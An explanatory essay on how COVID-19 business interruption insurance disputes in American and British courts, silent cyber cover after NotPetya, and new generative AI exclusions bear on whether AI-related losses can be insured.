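# COVID-19 business interruption insurance disputes and the insurability of AI risk

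## How insurance pools risk, and why viruses were excluded in 2006

In the spring of 2020, governments ordered businesses to close to slow the spread of COVID-19, and most American insurers refused to pay for the income those businesses lost. Writers on artificial intelligence cite the disputes that followed as evidence that insurers will contest or exclude losses caused by AI, and that AI losses striking many policyholders at once may exceed what private insurers can pay. A fact that supports one of these claims may have no bearing on the other, because the first is about the wording of contracts and the second is about how much money insurers hold.

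### What a business interruption policy pays for

Business interruption insurance replaces income that a business loses while it cannot operate normally. American firms usually get it as part of a property policy, which also covers the building and its contents. If fire destroys a restaurant's kitchen, the property cover pays for a new one, while the business interruption cover pays the profit the restaurant would have earned during the rebuilding, and often the rent, wages and loan payments due in that time. Between 30% and 40% of small business owners carry it, according to *Business Interruption and Business Owner Policy*, an explainer from the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), the body of American state insurance regulators.

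Much of the wording comes from a single drafting house, the Insurance Services Office (ISO), now part of the data company Verisk, whose standard forms insurers may adopt or alter. The law professor Jerry (2020), in *Reflections on COVID-19, Insurance, Business Interruption, Systemic Risk, and the Future*, took ISO's package policy for small businesses apart clause by clause. A policyholder who wants to recover lost income has to prove six things:

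1. It actually lost income.
2. It had to suspend its operations. Most courts read this as a complete stop, so a restaurant that still sells takeaway meals may fail here.
3. The loss fell within the "period of restoration", the time it should reasonably take to repair or replace the property, up to twelve months.
4. The suspended operations were at the address that the policy lists.
5. The cause was one that the policy covers.
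6. "Direct physical loss of or damage to" property at that address caused the suspension.

The fifth condition is less strict than it looks because ISO's default form is "all-risk", meaning that every cause of physical loss counts unless an exclusion (a term that removes a named cause or kind of loss from cover) applies. In a policy with no virus exclusion, coverage therefore depends almost entirely on the sixth condition. The central question in the American lawsuits became whether a virus on the tables or a governor's order could satisfy that condition.

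The same policy has a separate clause, called civil authority cover, for closures ordered by officials. It applies only if a cause that the policy covers damages other property within a mile of the insured address, and officials bar access to the area around the damaged property because of that damage. Payment begins 72 hours after the first order and lasts at most four weeks. In the NAIC's example, a tornado wrecks part of a town, the authorities cordon off the streets, and an undamaged shop cannot open. A statewide order meant to stop people from infecting one another is very different from that example.

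A non-damage extension, by contrast, pays for lost income even if no property is damaged anywhere. *All (Mostly) Quiet on the Business Interruption Front* (West, 2022) sorts the British versions into three kinds. Prevention-of-access clauses apply when government action blocks or hinders use of the premises. Disease clauses apply when a notifiable disease, one that doctors must report to the authorities, occurs within a set distance of the business. Hybrid clauses apply when the government restricts the business because of such a disease.

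Insurers understood the difference between ordinary cover and these extensions long before 2020. In its 2008 report *Pandemic*, the London insurance market Lloyd's made a version of each of the two arguments, but about different products. It found it hard to see how a pandemic could trigger ordinary business interruption cover, though it expected a "search for deep pockets" if one came. It did worry about hotel policies that pay when guests fall ill. Isolated outbreaks were a manageable risk, but a pandemic might produce claims on every such policy at the same time. Insurers call this accumulation risk, the danger that one event produces claims on many of an insurer's policies.

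### Why pooling fails when losses share a cause

An insurer can promise to pay a loss far larger than any single premium because most policyholders have no loss in a given year. How safe the promise is depends on how far losses move together. Take an insurer with n policies. Let σ² be the variance of the yearly loss on each one, a measure of how widely the loss scatters around its average, and let ρ be the correlation between the losses on any two of them (0 if they are independent, 1 if they always coincide). The variance of the average loss per policy is then

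σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/n]

The second term shrinks towards zero as n grows, which is the law of large numbers. The first term does not contain n, so the variance never falls below ρσ², however many policies the insurer sells.

An insurer with 10,000 policies, each with a 1% chance of a $100,000 claim in a year, expects to pay $10 million a year. If the losses are independent, the standard deviation of total claims is about $1 million, and a year with $12 million in claims is a bad one. If ρ is 0.05 instead, then when one policyholder has a claim, the chance that any particular other policyholder has one too rises from 1% to about 6%. Even this small correlation raises the standard deviation to about $22 million. An insurer that wants two standard deviations of capital in reserve needs about $2 million if losses are independent, but about $45 million if ρ is 0.05, which is more than four times a year's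 expected claims.

Growing to a million policies barely helps the second insurer, whose losses have a correlation (ρ) of 0.05. Its standard deviation falls only from 223% of expected claims to 222%, compared with a fall from 10% to 1% when losses are independent.

Insurers have long covered hurricanes and earthquakes, which cause correlated losses, meaning losses that tend to strike many policyholders together because they share a cause. They manage these losses by widening the pool to include policyholders the event won't reach, largely through reinsurance, the insurance that insurers themselves buy. As Jerry notes, a hurricane will not flood the entire planet, so premiums from Germany and Japan can help pay for damage in Florida. This approach is less effective for a pandemic, which reaches all three places.

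The remaining option is to spread the loss over time, but the loss may come before insurers have collected enough premiums to cover it. Jerry gives the example of a $100 billion earthquake that happens once every 40 years on average. The fair premium is $2.5 billion a year, before expenses. If the earthquake happens in year ten, insurers have collected only $25 billion and must find the other $75 billion elsewhere.

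### Berliner's criteria, applied to a pandemic

Insurability is the degree to which private insurers can price, pool and pay for a risk at a premium buyers accept. The usual checklist is the nine criteria that the insurance theorist Baruch Berliner set out in 1982. Five are actuarial, two concern the market and two concern society. *An Investigation into the Insurability of Pandemic Risk* (Schanz, Eling and colleagues, 2020) applied all nine to pandemic business interruption. The Geneva Association, whose members are the chief executives of insurers and reinsurers, published the paper, and the industry had an obvious interest in the answer.

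| Criterion | Meaning | Pandemic business interruption, in the judgement of Schanz and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Randomness and independence | Losses are accidental and separate, so insurers can estimate how likely they are | Governments choose to lock down, and the closures hit everyone together |
| Maximum possible loss | No single event can bankrupt the insurer | Claims pile up beyond control and could ruin the pool |
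| Average loss per event | The typical loss is moderate | Only payment limits and exclusions could keep it moderate |
| Exposure units | There are enough separate policyholders to form a pool | The whole economy suffers at once, so there are too few |
| Information asymmetry | Buyers neither hide their risk nor grow careless once they have cover | The most exposed trades would buy, and would then take less care |
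| Premiums | The price covers the insurer's costs and buyers can afford it | No workable price exists when most of the pool has a loss together |
| Cover limits | The caps on payment leave something worth buying | A trigger without physical damage is hard to define |
| Public policy | The cover fits society's values | The cover serves the public, though governments might make it compulsory |
| Legal restrictions | The law lets insurers sell it | Governments might rewrite the rules in an emergency |

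Under Berliner's rule, a risk that fails even one criterion is uninsurable for a professional insurer. An article in Asia Insurance Review counted six of the nine criteria as insurmountable for pandemic business interruption. That tally somewhat overstates the case, because several of the six describe the same problem. Strong correlation between losses, meaning a large ρ in the formula, reduces the number of independent policyholders, makes the worst case enormous and makes the premium unaffordable.

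Schanz and colleagues also make a second argument, which doesn't depend on correlation. Businesses close in a pandemic mostly because of government policy, and insurers had no data on lockdowns to use in setting a price. Insuring against lockdowns would also create an unusual kind of moral hazard (the tendency to take less care when somebody else bears the cost), because officials would decide how long businesses stay shut while insurers paid for the losses.

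However, an insurance product for business losses in a pandemic, PathogenRX, was on sale before 2020, though Schanz and colleagues note that few firms bought it. Insurers could evidently cover part of the risk, with a cap on payouts. "Uninsurable" therefore makes sense here only if it refers to full cover for a large part of the economy.

### How large the loss was, and who did the counting

The best-known figures for that full cover came from insurers' own organisations. The American Property Casualty Insurance Association (APCIA) is a trade group representing nearly 60% of the American property and casualty market. Early in the pandemic, it estimated the losses of businesses with 100 or fewer employees at $220 billion to $383 billion a month, in a statement preserved in InsuranceNewsNet's *Insurance Perspective on COVID-19*. It then raised the range to $255 billion to $431 billion, as Reinsurance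 News reported. The upper figure was circulating by 7 April, the date of *Analysis Offers New Estimate of COVID-19 Business Interruption Losses* (2020). West attributes a similar figure, around $400 billion a month, to the Insurance Information Institute, another industry organisation. The rating agency A.M. Best estimated $294 billion for small firms.

APCIA gave its fullest breakdown to New York legislators in May 2020, in *Testimony of the American Property Casualty Insurance Association* (Baldwin and Cooper, 2020). It compared the losses with the capital and surplus of all American property and casualty insurers, about $800 billion. Insurers hold this money beyond what they expect to owe, and it backs home and car policies as well as business ones. The last column below divides one figure by the other.

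| Whose losses | Estimated loss per month | Months to use up $800 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Firms with fewer than 100 employees that had some business interruption cover | $52–223 billion | 4 to 15 |
| All firms with fewer than 100 employees, with or without that cover | $255–431 billion | 2 to 3 |
| All businesses | $1–1.1 trillion | Less than 1 |

The pandemic was also reducing insurers' surplus through falling markets. Baldwin and Cooper reported that these had already cost insurers $87 billion of it, before any payments for closures.

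Insurers took the middle range to legislators, and it includes firms that had never bought the insurance. Even the first row assumes that every policy pays, whatever its exclusions. For an article republished by Carrier Management (2020), Reuters asked two professors of insurance about the estimate. Lawrence Powell put the maximum at $120 billion a month. Tyler Leverty thought the cost "would be in the millions per month" if one counted only businesses whose policies had no pandemic exclusion. APCIA stood by its numbers, which members of the Washington, D.C. council had already cited before the council shelved a bill to make insurers pay.

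Both sides were partly right, because they were answering different questions. The larger figures are rough, but even half those amounts would make it very hard to argue that private insurers could have covered every business in the country against a lockdown. The regulators agreed. In a March 2020 statement quoted by Baldwin and Cooper, the NAIC said that insurance works when "a relatively small number of claims are spread across a broader group". But the larger figures are close to useless for working out what insurers owed under the policies they had sold.

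Schanz and colleagues' global comparison has the same limitation. They calculate that insurers would need 150 years of business interruption premiums, at about $30 billion a year, to cover the $4.5 trillion that the world economy lost in 2020, but they concede in a footnote that lost output is not a perfect proxy for business interruption losses.

### The virus exclusion of 2006

In 2006, insurers started rewriting their policies to exclude viruses, prompted by SARS, a respiratory disease that spread through Asia and beyond from 2002 to 2004. According to the NAIC, the outbreak cost insurers heavily, and the hotel chain Mandarin Oriental received $16 million for business interruption.

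On 6 July 2006 ISO sent insurers a circular about a new endorsement, a form that attaches to a policy and changes its terms. The circular, *New Endorsements Filed to Address Exclusion of Loss Due to Virus* (Podoshen, 2006), includes the full one-page text of the endorsement, numbered CP 01 40 07 06. Under it, the insurer "will not pay for loss or damage caused by or resulting from" viruses, bacteria or any other microorganism that can make people ill. The exclusion applies to every part of the policy, including business income and civil authority cover. The endorsement also states that if the exclusion does not apply to a loss, that does not by itself mean the policy covers it.

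The circular's examples of contaminants are rotavirus, SARS, influenza "such as avian flu", legionella, anthrax, and listeria growing in milk. ISO gave several reasons for the new virus exclusion. Property policies already excluded pollution in terms broad enough to include contamination, but some courts applied that exclusion narrowly. Whether a contaminated building had suffered property damage "may be a point of disagreement". Exclusions for specific substances, such as those ISO had already written for mould and silica dust, tended to prevent lawsuits. And if a pandemic came, policyholders might seek payment for losses that insurers had never meant to cover.

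The circular also said that property policies "have not been a source of recovery" for contamination by disease-causing agents. This historical claim is doubtful. The Mandarin Oriental payment came before the circular, although a hotel chain in Asia may well have had a disease extension that ISO's American forms lacked. *Shifting Momentum in COVID Business Interruption Litigation* (2022), by the policyholders' law firm Anderson Kill, also lists a 2005 federal appeals decision about E. coli among its precedents for cover without structural damage.

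*Infected Judgment* (Knutsen and Stempel, 2020) argues that insurers would not have needed a new exclusion if the older wording had clearly excluded viruses, so a policy without one should cover them, provided there was physical loss or damage. The circular does not justify that conclusion, because a drafter who thinks a point is arguable has good reason to settle it in advance, however a court would have ruled. It does show that ISO expected the dispute. This is useful evidence for the first of the two claims about AI, since insurers moved to exclude a risk well before it had cost them much in the United States. It is almost no evidence for the second, because ISO's stated reasons were about wording and litigation, and ISO did not say that a pandemic would exhaust insurers' capital.

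ISO's products are advisory, and the circular describes them as available for "optional use" by each insurer, but many insurers adopted the exclusion. Insurance Journal reported that a second drafting body, the American Association of Insurance Services, with more than 600 insurers using its forms, filed a similar exclusion later in 2006 that also named loss of access to property. In 2012 ISO moved its own exclusion into the body of the small-business policy. Jerry notes that the exclusion there comes under a stricter preamble, which rules out coverage for a loss if a virus contributed to it even indirectly and in any sequence with other causes.

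By 2020, 83% of commercial property policies excluded viruses, communicable disease or pandemics, according to an NAIC figure cited by Anderson Kill. Washington's insurance commissioner reviewed 84 insurers and insurance groups with some 194,000 policies that included business interruption or civil authority cover, and found that the vast majority had such an exclusion, according to Insurance Journal's *Washington Commissioner Says Most Business Insurance Policies Exclude Pandemic, Virus Coverage* (2020). Knutsen and Stempel suspect that estimates above 80% are too high, and point to Cincinnati Insurance, a defendant in nearly 200 cases, whose policies tended to have no virus exclusion. But lawsuits are a poor sample for estimating how common the exclusion was, because policyholders who had it in their policies had much less reason to sue.

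The 83% is a share of policies, not dollars. If the remaining 17% were typical of the small firms in the first row of APCIA's breakdown, their losses would have been between $9 billion and $38 billion a month. At $38 billion a month, the industry's surplus would have lasted nearly two years. Leverty's estimate was far lower. The true figure could also be higher, because APCIA's small-business ranges leave out large corporations, which negotiate their own policy wording, often without the standard virus exclusion.

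## What American and British courts decided about pandemic claims

### The American suits

American businesses that claimed for lost income met what Law360 called "widespread denials", and many sued. Anderson and Seaman (2022), in *Part Three*, report about 2,122 coverage cases by mid-December 2021, 1,923 of them involving business interruption, based on a litigation tracker at the University of Pennsylvania's law school. About a year into the pandemic, according to *COVID-19 Business Interruption Insurance Litigation One Year Later*, restaurants and other food businesses had brought over a third of the suits, and roughly a third of all suits involved policies with no virus exclusion. Insurers had won dismissal in 93% of 241 decided cases, apparently the federal ones. Policyholders were doing much better in state courts.

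A dismissal at this stage means that the business would lose even if everything in its complaint were true. The tracker's staff published running counts, including Bender's *Update on Dismissals Without Prejudice* (2021). The virus exclusion made dismissal more likely. By late October 2020, judges had dismissed 24 of 29 suits over policies with the exclusion, but only 7 of 16 over policies without it. These numbers are small, and a business that survived a motion to dismiss had not yet won its case. By February 2021, policyholders had also dropped 197 cases, about twice the 99 that judges had dismissed for good. Some of the dropped cases may have been settled.

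### The argument over "direct physical loss or damage"

Some businesses argued that the virus had contaminated their air and surfaces. Others argued that the closure orders had deprived them of their property, whether or not the virus was there. Insurers told both groups that nothing had happened to their buildings.

Justice Earls set out both sides at length in the Supreme Court of North Carolina's *N. State Deli, LLC v. Cincinnati Ins. Co.* (2024), a suit by a group of bars and restaurants. Their policies defined "loss" as "accidental physical loss or accidental physical damage" without defining those terms further. Cincinnati Insurance argued that losing a car is different from losing the use of a car. The restaurants pointed to the word "or". They argued that if the policy covered loss as well as damage, "loss" had to mean something other than damage, and that an owner who cannot use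 a dining room has lost it in an ordinary sense. Cincinnati replied that "loss" could mean theft or total destruction, and "damage" anything less.

They also disagreed about the period of restoration. Under the policy, it ended when the owner should have repaired the property, when business resumed at a new permanent address, or after twelve months, whichever came first. Cincinnati inferred that the policy did not cover a loss with nothing to repair. The court thought a reasonable buyer would apply the twelve-month limit to such a loss.

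Earls compared the restaurants to a house that nobody can live in because it smells of cat urine. New Hampshire's highest court had accepted in 2015 that such a smell could be a physical loss. The comparison works better for a business with virus in its air than for one closed by a governor's order, because the smell, like the virus, is inside the building.

Policyholders also argued, as Knutsen and Stempel did in 2020, that the virus exclusion of 2006 would be pointless if a virus could never cause physical loss. This argument helped only businesses whose own policies lacked the exclusion, so they had to rely on the wording of other people's contracts. Cincinnati objected to that reliance. The Supreme Court of North Carolina answered that an all-risk policy defines its cover by what it excludes, so buyers need to know what other insurers exclude to know what they have bought. One restaurant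 owner, who remembered a norovirus outbreak, said he had asked his broker for virus cover and that the broker had indicated he had it.

An exclusion only removes cover that would otherwise exist. A court that finds no physical loss never reaches the exclusions, so the absence of one does not help the claim. North Carolina precedents support this distinction by holding that "all risks" does not include "all losses". In Earls's illustration, an alien spaceship that crashes into a restaurant causes a covered loss, but one that dumps glitter on it probably does not, because the owner can vacuum it up. The exclusion would still apply to some losses on the insurers' reading. For example, listeria growing in milk, which the drafters cited in 2006, ruins physical stock. This greatly weakens the argument that the insurers' reading makes the exclusion pointless, though it leaves open what an ordinary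 buyer would have expected.

### The majority rule and its exceptions

Most appellate courts sided with insurers. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, joined the other federal circuits in October 2021, as Crowell & Moring's *Ninth Circuit Agrees with Other Federal Appellate Circuits* (2021) reported. But state law governs insurance contracts, so state supreme courts have final authority over how to interpret them. Nevada's supreme court ruled in *JGB* (2023) that direct physical loss requires "material or tangible destruction or dispossession" resulting from an impact on the property itself. Virus in the air or on surfaces did not meet that standard. An AI system that stops working but leaves the building intact presumably would not meet it either.

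The dentist Timothy Ungarean won his pandemic claim in Pennsylvania's lower courts, but the state's supreme court reversed those rulings in 2024. A federal judge had been waiting since late 2022 to see how Pennsylvania's courts would rule. After the reversal, he dismissed the Philadelphia Eagles' and 76ers' suits, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Tosses Philadelphia Eagles and 76ers Covid Loss Cases* (2024).

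By December 2024 only two state supreme courts had ruled for policyholders (McGuireWoods, *North Carolina Supreme Court Unlocks the Door to COVID-19 Business Interruption Coverage*, 2024). Vermont's was the first, in a 2022 case brought by the shipbuilder Huntington Ingalls. It held that "persistent destruction or deprivation" of property counted as a loss if a physical event or condition had caused it. The court ruled at the pleading stage, so the company still had to prove that the virus had caused such a loss at its shipyards.

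The North Carolina Supreme Court went further in December 2024 and held that the restaurants had cover. It found both readings of "direct physical loss" reasonable and applied the old rule that ambiguity counts against the insurer that wrote the policy. It also took the variety of definitions in other courts' opinions as a sign of ambiguity. That is weak evidence, because only one of the six definitions it listed, Vermont's, came from a court that had sided with the policyholder. On the same day, in the Cato Corporation's suit against Zurich, it again found the phrase ambiguous, but Cato lost because its policy had a contamination exclusion, according to Plunkett Cooney's *COVID-19 Coverage Update* (2025).

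The majority rule still stood in 2026. On 3 March, the Ninth Circuit followed *JGB* in *Treasure Island, LLC v. Affiliated FM Insurance Company* (2026) and rejected a Las Vegas casino resort's business interruption claim. The court added that the virus had evidently not made the property unusable, because the resort had reopened with the virus still there.

Treasure Island's policy also had two communicable disease provisions, which cover losses from disease actually present on the property. The judges revived the claim under these provisions. The resort had evidence that two employees caught COVID-19 during the policy period and that management had decided to close before the governor ordered it to, and its expert was 99.99% certain that the virus was on site. The policy's contamination exclusion named viruses, but the judges read the disease provisions as exceptions to it, because courts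 resolve conflicts between policy terms against the insurer. The ruling is not binding precedent, and the resort still has to prove its case.

### Why the British regulator sued

British insurers also refused thousands of claims, but the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms, went to court on the policyholders' behalf. It used a scheme that lets judges settle questions of general importance to financial markets without waiting for a particular customer's dispute. Eight leading insurers agreed to take part. The judges had to decide, on agreed and assumed facts, what the wordings of 21 sample policies meant and whether they offered cover in principle.

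According to the UK Supreme Court's judgment in *Financial Conduct Authority v Arch Insurance (UK) Ltd and others* (2021), the case could affect some 700 types of policy, more than 60 insurers and 370,000 policyholders. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) filed its claim on 9 June 2020. JD Supra's *A New Approach to Causation* reported that in September the High Court found at least some cover under 12 of the 21 policy wordings. The Supreme Court took the appeal directly and ruled on 15 January 2021, substantially allowing the FCA's appeal and dismissing the insurers' appeals.

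All the sample policies had non-damage extensions, so policyholders did not have to show that the virus had damaged a building. The dispute was about prevention-of-access clauses, hybrid clauses, trends clauses and disease clauses, which typically covered disease within 25 miles of the premises. Trends clauses set the amount of a payment by adjusting the previous year's results to estimate what the business would have earned if the insured event had not happened.

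On access, the insurers argued that a restriction was "imposed" by an authority only if it had the force of law. The UK Supreme Court held that a clear, mandatory instruction could be enough, and suggested that some of the Prime Minister's televised instructions might qualify. It agreed with the insurers that a business had to be unable to use its premises, not merely hindered in using them, but held that this could apply to a distinct part of the premises or a distinct activity. A restaurant that already sold takeaway meals could therefore claim for its closed dining room even if it kept selling them. The High Court had ruled out such claims by requiring complete closure.

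### How one local infection could cause a national lockdown

The disease clauses gave the judges more trouble. The High Court had read them generously: once a single case occurred within 25 miles, the policy covered the effects of COVID-19 everywhere. Three of the five Supreme Court justices rejected that reading and accepted the insurers' view of the words. Each person's illness was a separate "occurrence", and the clause covered only the effects of illnesses inside the circle. The insurers then argued as follows:

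1. The policy pays only for losses that cases inside the circle caused.
2. The government closed businesses because of cases all over the country.
3. If nobody inside the circle had fallen ill, the government would have imposed the same lockdown.
4. So the local cases did not cause the loss, and the insurer owes nothing.

The third step is the "but for" test, under which one event causes another only if the second would not have happened without the first. The test is sensible for a simple loss such as a kitchen fire. Insurers argued that the lockdown would have happened even without the cases near a given policyholder. The same argument applies to every address in Britain, so if it is sound, no group of local cases caused the lockdown anywhere, and a clause that covers notifiable disease would pay least in the worst outbreaks.

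The justices answered with an example from the legal scholar Jane Stapleton, which *The law of causation* recounts. Twenty people push a bus over a cliff, when thirteen would have been enough. If any one of them had not pushed, the bus would still have fallen, so by the "but for" test no individual caused the fall, which is absurd. In general, if N cases occurred and K would have been enough to cause the lockdown, the cases in any area with N − K or fewer do not count as a cause under the test. With the bus, N − K is seven, so under the test no group of seven or fewer pushers caused the fall.

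The court therefore treated every case that had occurred by the date of a government measure as an equally effective cause of that measure. A business only had to show that at least one of those cases was inside its circle. The insurers' fallback was to weigh all the cases inside the circle against all those outside, which the justices rejected as unworkable and unreasonable.

The insurers had a strong argument that the distance limit does very little if one infection triggers full cover for the effects of a national lockdown. A 25-mile radius takes in nearly 2,000 square miles. One Hiscox policy used a one-mile radius, which takes in about three square miles, and the company argued that such a limit would have no commercial purpose if the clause covered wide epidemics. Under the Supreme Court's reading, the limit still has some effect, since a business with no case inside its radius gets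 nothing. In practice, though, the court reached a result close to the High Court's by different reasoning. The justices defended their approach as a reading of what these contracts were meant to do, and did not abolish the "but for" test for other cases.

### *Orient-Express* and the amount of the loss

Trends clauses could still have reduced payments to almost nothing for policyholders who won on causation. Insurers relied on *Orient-Express*, a 2010 decision about a hurricane-damaged hotel in New Orleans. The insurer in that case argued that the hotel would have had few guests even without the damage, because the storms had wrecked the city around it. The arbitrators and then the High Court agreed, so the hotel could not recover income it would have lost anyway.

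Suppose a pub normally takes £10,000 a week. Takings fall to £6,000 as customers stay away, and then the government orders it to close. The insurers would have based the claim on what the pub might take if it were open in the middle of a pandemic, which might be £2,000. The High Court would have let them start from about £6,000, to reflect the decline before the closure. The Supreme Court would have started from £10,000. It held that insurers could adjust for unrelated trends, but not for other effects of the event behind the claim.

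That meant overruling *Orient-Express*. Lord Hamblen and Lord Leggatt, who wrote the main judgment, had both decided the hotel's case the other way, Leggatt as one of the three arbitrators and Hamblen as the judge who upheld their award.

### Payments and later rulings

By 6 March 2023, insurers had paid £1.41 billion in final settlements on 36,904 claims and another £295 million in interim payments on 1,074 open claims, according to the FCA's *Business interruption insurance test case* (2023). The final settlements averaged about £38,000 and the interim payments about £275,000, so the open claims were larger on average. The total of £1.7 billion is incomplete because the FCA left out large-risk contracts and policies with five or fewer claims. Low policy limits helped keep the total down. A group of Hiscox policyholders told the Supreme Court that their cover was generally limited to £50,000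 or £100,000.

Later English cases have extended this reasoning and addressed how much insurers owe. In *London International Exhibition Centre v RSA*, the Court of Appeal held in 2024 that the same approach to causation applies to clauses that require disease at the premises themselves. In *Bath Racecourse v Liberty Mutual*, it ruled in 2025 that insurers could deduct furlough money, the government's contribution to the wages of idle staff. Time limits are also in dispute. An open letter asked the FCA to restore its "stop the clock" guidance in view of these two cases, and to make insurers confirm that they would not reject claims for being out of time.

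### How much of the difference came from the wording

Most of the difference between the American and British results came from policy wording. The FCA's test case, *FCA v Arch*, concerned policies that pay without property damage, so a British firm with only ordinary damage cover gained nothing from it. Most of the American suits concerned policies that require property damage. Wording also led to different results within the United States. In *Treasure Island*, the same three judges rejected a closed casino's claim under one clause and revived it under another. Two North Carolina decisions issued on the same day came out differently because of a single exclusion.

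Courts in North Carolina and Nevada disagreed about nearly identical policy wording, even though both states read ambiguous terms against the insurer. They differed over whether "direct physical loss" was ambiguous, and policyholders won on that question in very few states.

The law of causation made a bigger difference. Pointon, Thompson and Soar (2021) point out in *FCA v Arch Insurance (UK) Ltd and others* that the Supreme Court kept to the express words about what the policies insured but was flexible about causation. If it had applied the "but for" test and followed *Orient-Express*, insurers would have paid very little under the same disease clauses. American law may be less generous even where the wording is similar. Treasure Island got its disease claim revived by presenting evidence that it would have closed even without the governor's order, whereas an English business with a comparable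 clause needs to show only that there was a case of the disease on its premises before the government acted.

The effect of procedure is harder to measure. An American insurer can often move a suit from state to federal court if the policyholder comes from another state. Bender's colleague Tom Baker found in January 2021 that 358 of 1,099 federal cases had begun in state courts, where policyholders were having more success. These moves probably changed fewer final results than the early figures suggested, because most state supreme courts that later considered the question agreed with the federal judges. Procedure affected speed and cost more than results. The British test case gave hundreds of thousands of policyholders an answer in seven months, while Treasure Island, which sued in 2020, was still waiting in March 2026 for a decision on whether its disease provisions covered its losses.

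## Policies that do not mention cyberattacks or AI, and the exclusions added to them

The pandemic suits concerned wording in the policies, but a harder problem arises when a policy does not mention the cause of the loss. Insurers call this silent cover, meaning that the policy might cover a risk it neither expressly includes nor excludes. Under affirmative cover, the policy names the risk and the insurer agrees to pay for it. If a hacker tampers with a factory's controls and starts a fire, an ordinary fire policy probably covers the damage, even though the insurer did not consider hackers when setting the price. The owner cannot be sure of being paid until a claim succeeds, and the insurer has taken on a risk without charging for it.

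### NotPetya and the war exclusion

On 27 June 2017, hackers used an update to a Ukrainian accounting program to release NotPetya, malware that wiped the computers it reached. It spread far beyond Ukraine, and a White House assessment put the total damage at about $10 billion. The American and British governments blamed Russia's military.

Two large American victims claimed on their property policies. The drug company Merck put its loss at about $1.4 billion after the malware hit some 40,000 of its computers. The food company Mondelez claimed more than $100 million after losing about 1,700 servers and 24,000 laptops. Merck's policies covered the destruction and corruption of data and software, and Mondelez's policy even named malicious code as a cause of loss. The policies lacked wording only on malware released by a foreign state, so the two claims, though standard examples of silent cyber,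 are slightly misleading ones.

The insurers relied on an exclusion for "hostile or warlike action" by a government, its armed forces or its agents. They argued that Russia had released NotPetya to harm Ukraine, which made it a hostile act by a government, and that the exclusion did not require the use of armed force.

Judge Thomas Walsh of the New Jersey Superior Court rejected that argument in December 2021. He noted that insurers had kept essentially the same wording for many years while cyberattacks by states became common, so a policyholder could reasonably take it to mean traditional warfare. A New Jersey appeals court agreed in May 2023. It read the exclusion as requiring some kind of military action, and held that an attack on the civilian customers of an accounting software company did not qualify, even if Russia was behind it. The insurers still in the case, who were contesting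 about $700 million, appealed to the state's supreme court but settled in January 2024, shortly before oral argument. Mondelez had settled with its insurer, Zurich, in 2022. Neither company disclosed the terms.

Merck did far better than most American businesses that claimed for pandemic losses, largely because of its policy wording. Its policies already treated corrupted data as a covered loss, so the insurers could win only on an exclusion. An insurer has to prove that an exclusion applies, and any ambiguity counts against it. Most restaurants that claimed in 2020 failed to establish that they had suffered a physical loss at all.

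The case is good evidence that insurers will contest an expensive loss of a new kind. It also suggests that they may lose if they rely on an exclusion they never updated, which gives them a reason to write new ones.

### Lloyd's bulletin Y5258 and the state-backed attacks

The London market acted before Judge Walsh ruled. In January 2019 the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises British insurers' finances, told them to plan how they would reduce unintended cyber exposure. On 4 July Lloyd's (2019) issued Market Bulletin Y5258, which required every policy sold in its market either to grant cyber cover or to exclude it. Lloyd's classed policies that did neither as "non-affirmative".

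The rule applied first to policies covering a customer's own property, from 1 January 2020. Liability insurance and treaty reinsurance, which covers an insurer's whole portfolio of policies, were to follow in two phases during 2020 and 2021. "All risks" policies also had to address cyber losses explicitly. "Cyber" included accidents, such as lost data, as well as attacks. Where local law prevented a change of wording, underwriters had to count the policy as covering cyber losses when they calculated their exposure, even if a court might later decide otherwise.

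Y5258 let insurers choose whether to grant or exclude cover. A later bulletin, Y5381 of August 2022, restricted that choice. From 31 March 2023, standalone cyber policies had to exclude state-backed attacks that seriously impair a country's ability to function, and had to set out how the parties would decide whether a state was responsible. In a follow-up, Lloyd's explained that states may design such attacks "to cause systemic failures", though it accepted that many state-backed attacks pose no systemic risk and that systemic risk has other sources. Lloyd's was therefore concerned about accumulation risk in 2022, whereas in 2019 it had wanted clear contracts.

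### Why one AI error can fall under several policies

In *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) define silent AI exposure as an AI-related loss that falls under a policy whose drafters did not clearly have AI in mind. They think it is harder to deal with than silent cyber because AI may be the cause of a loss, the tool someone used to bring it about, the product that failed, or just part of the background.

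If an employer's AI hiring tool rejects older applicants and they sue, the claim falls under employment practices insurance. If shareholders sue because the company had praised the tool's fairness, the claim falls under directors and officers (D&O) insurance, which covers claims over how executives run a company. If the tool leaks the applicants' data, cyber insurance may cover the loss. The firm that built the tool would claim on its errors and omissions (E&O) insurance, which covers claims over faulty professional work. The law firm Fenwick's *The End of ‘Silent AI’?* calls this "classification risk", because cover depends more on how the claimant pleads the case than on the technology. Since each insurer narrows its own policy without looking at the others, a buyer with four policies may find that none of them pays.

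Early rulings suggest that a large share of these claims will be made against ordinary businesses. Insurance Insider's *Is the market headed towards a second silent cyber problem with AI?* (2026) cites Air Canada, whose chatbot promised a customer a bereavement discount that the airline did not offer. A Canadian tribunal held the airline liable, although the decision does not bind other courts. An insurer can exclude a ransomware attack because it is a distinct event, but a chatbot's promise is much harder to separate from the business that the policy was meant to cover, because it is part of how the airline deals with its customers.

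### ISO's forms and Berkley's "absolute" exclusion

In January 2026 ISO, which had written the optional virus exclusion of 2006, introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI. All three use the same definition, given in full in ISO's *Exclusion* (2025), the one-page form CG 40 48. The definition covers any trained machine-learning system that can "create content or responses", such as writing, pictures, sound, video or software. The insurer W. R. Berkley wrote its own, much broader exclusion for other kinds of policy.

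| Form | Policy it changes | Claims it removes |
|---|---|---|
| ISO CG 40 47 | Commercial general liability | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury arising out of generative AI |
| ISO CG 40 48 | Commercial general liability | Only personal and advertising injury arising out of generative AI |
| ISO CG 35 08 | Products and completed operations liability | Bodily injury and property damage arising out of generative AI |
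| Berkley's "absolute" exclusion | D&O, E&O and fiduciary liability | Claims arising out of anyone's use or development of any AI, the company's statements about AI, or breaches of AI laws |

General liability insurance pays when other people claim that a business harmed them. Its coverage for "personal and advertising injury" includes defamation and some copyright infringement in advertisements. An insurer worried mainly about chatbots that defame people can therefore attach the CG 40 48 exclusion and still cover physical injuries. Products and completed operations insurance covers harm from goods after they are sold and from work after it is finished.

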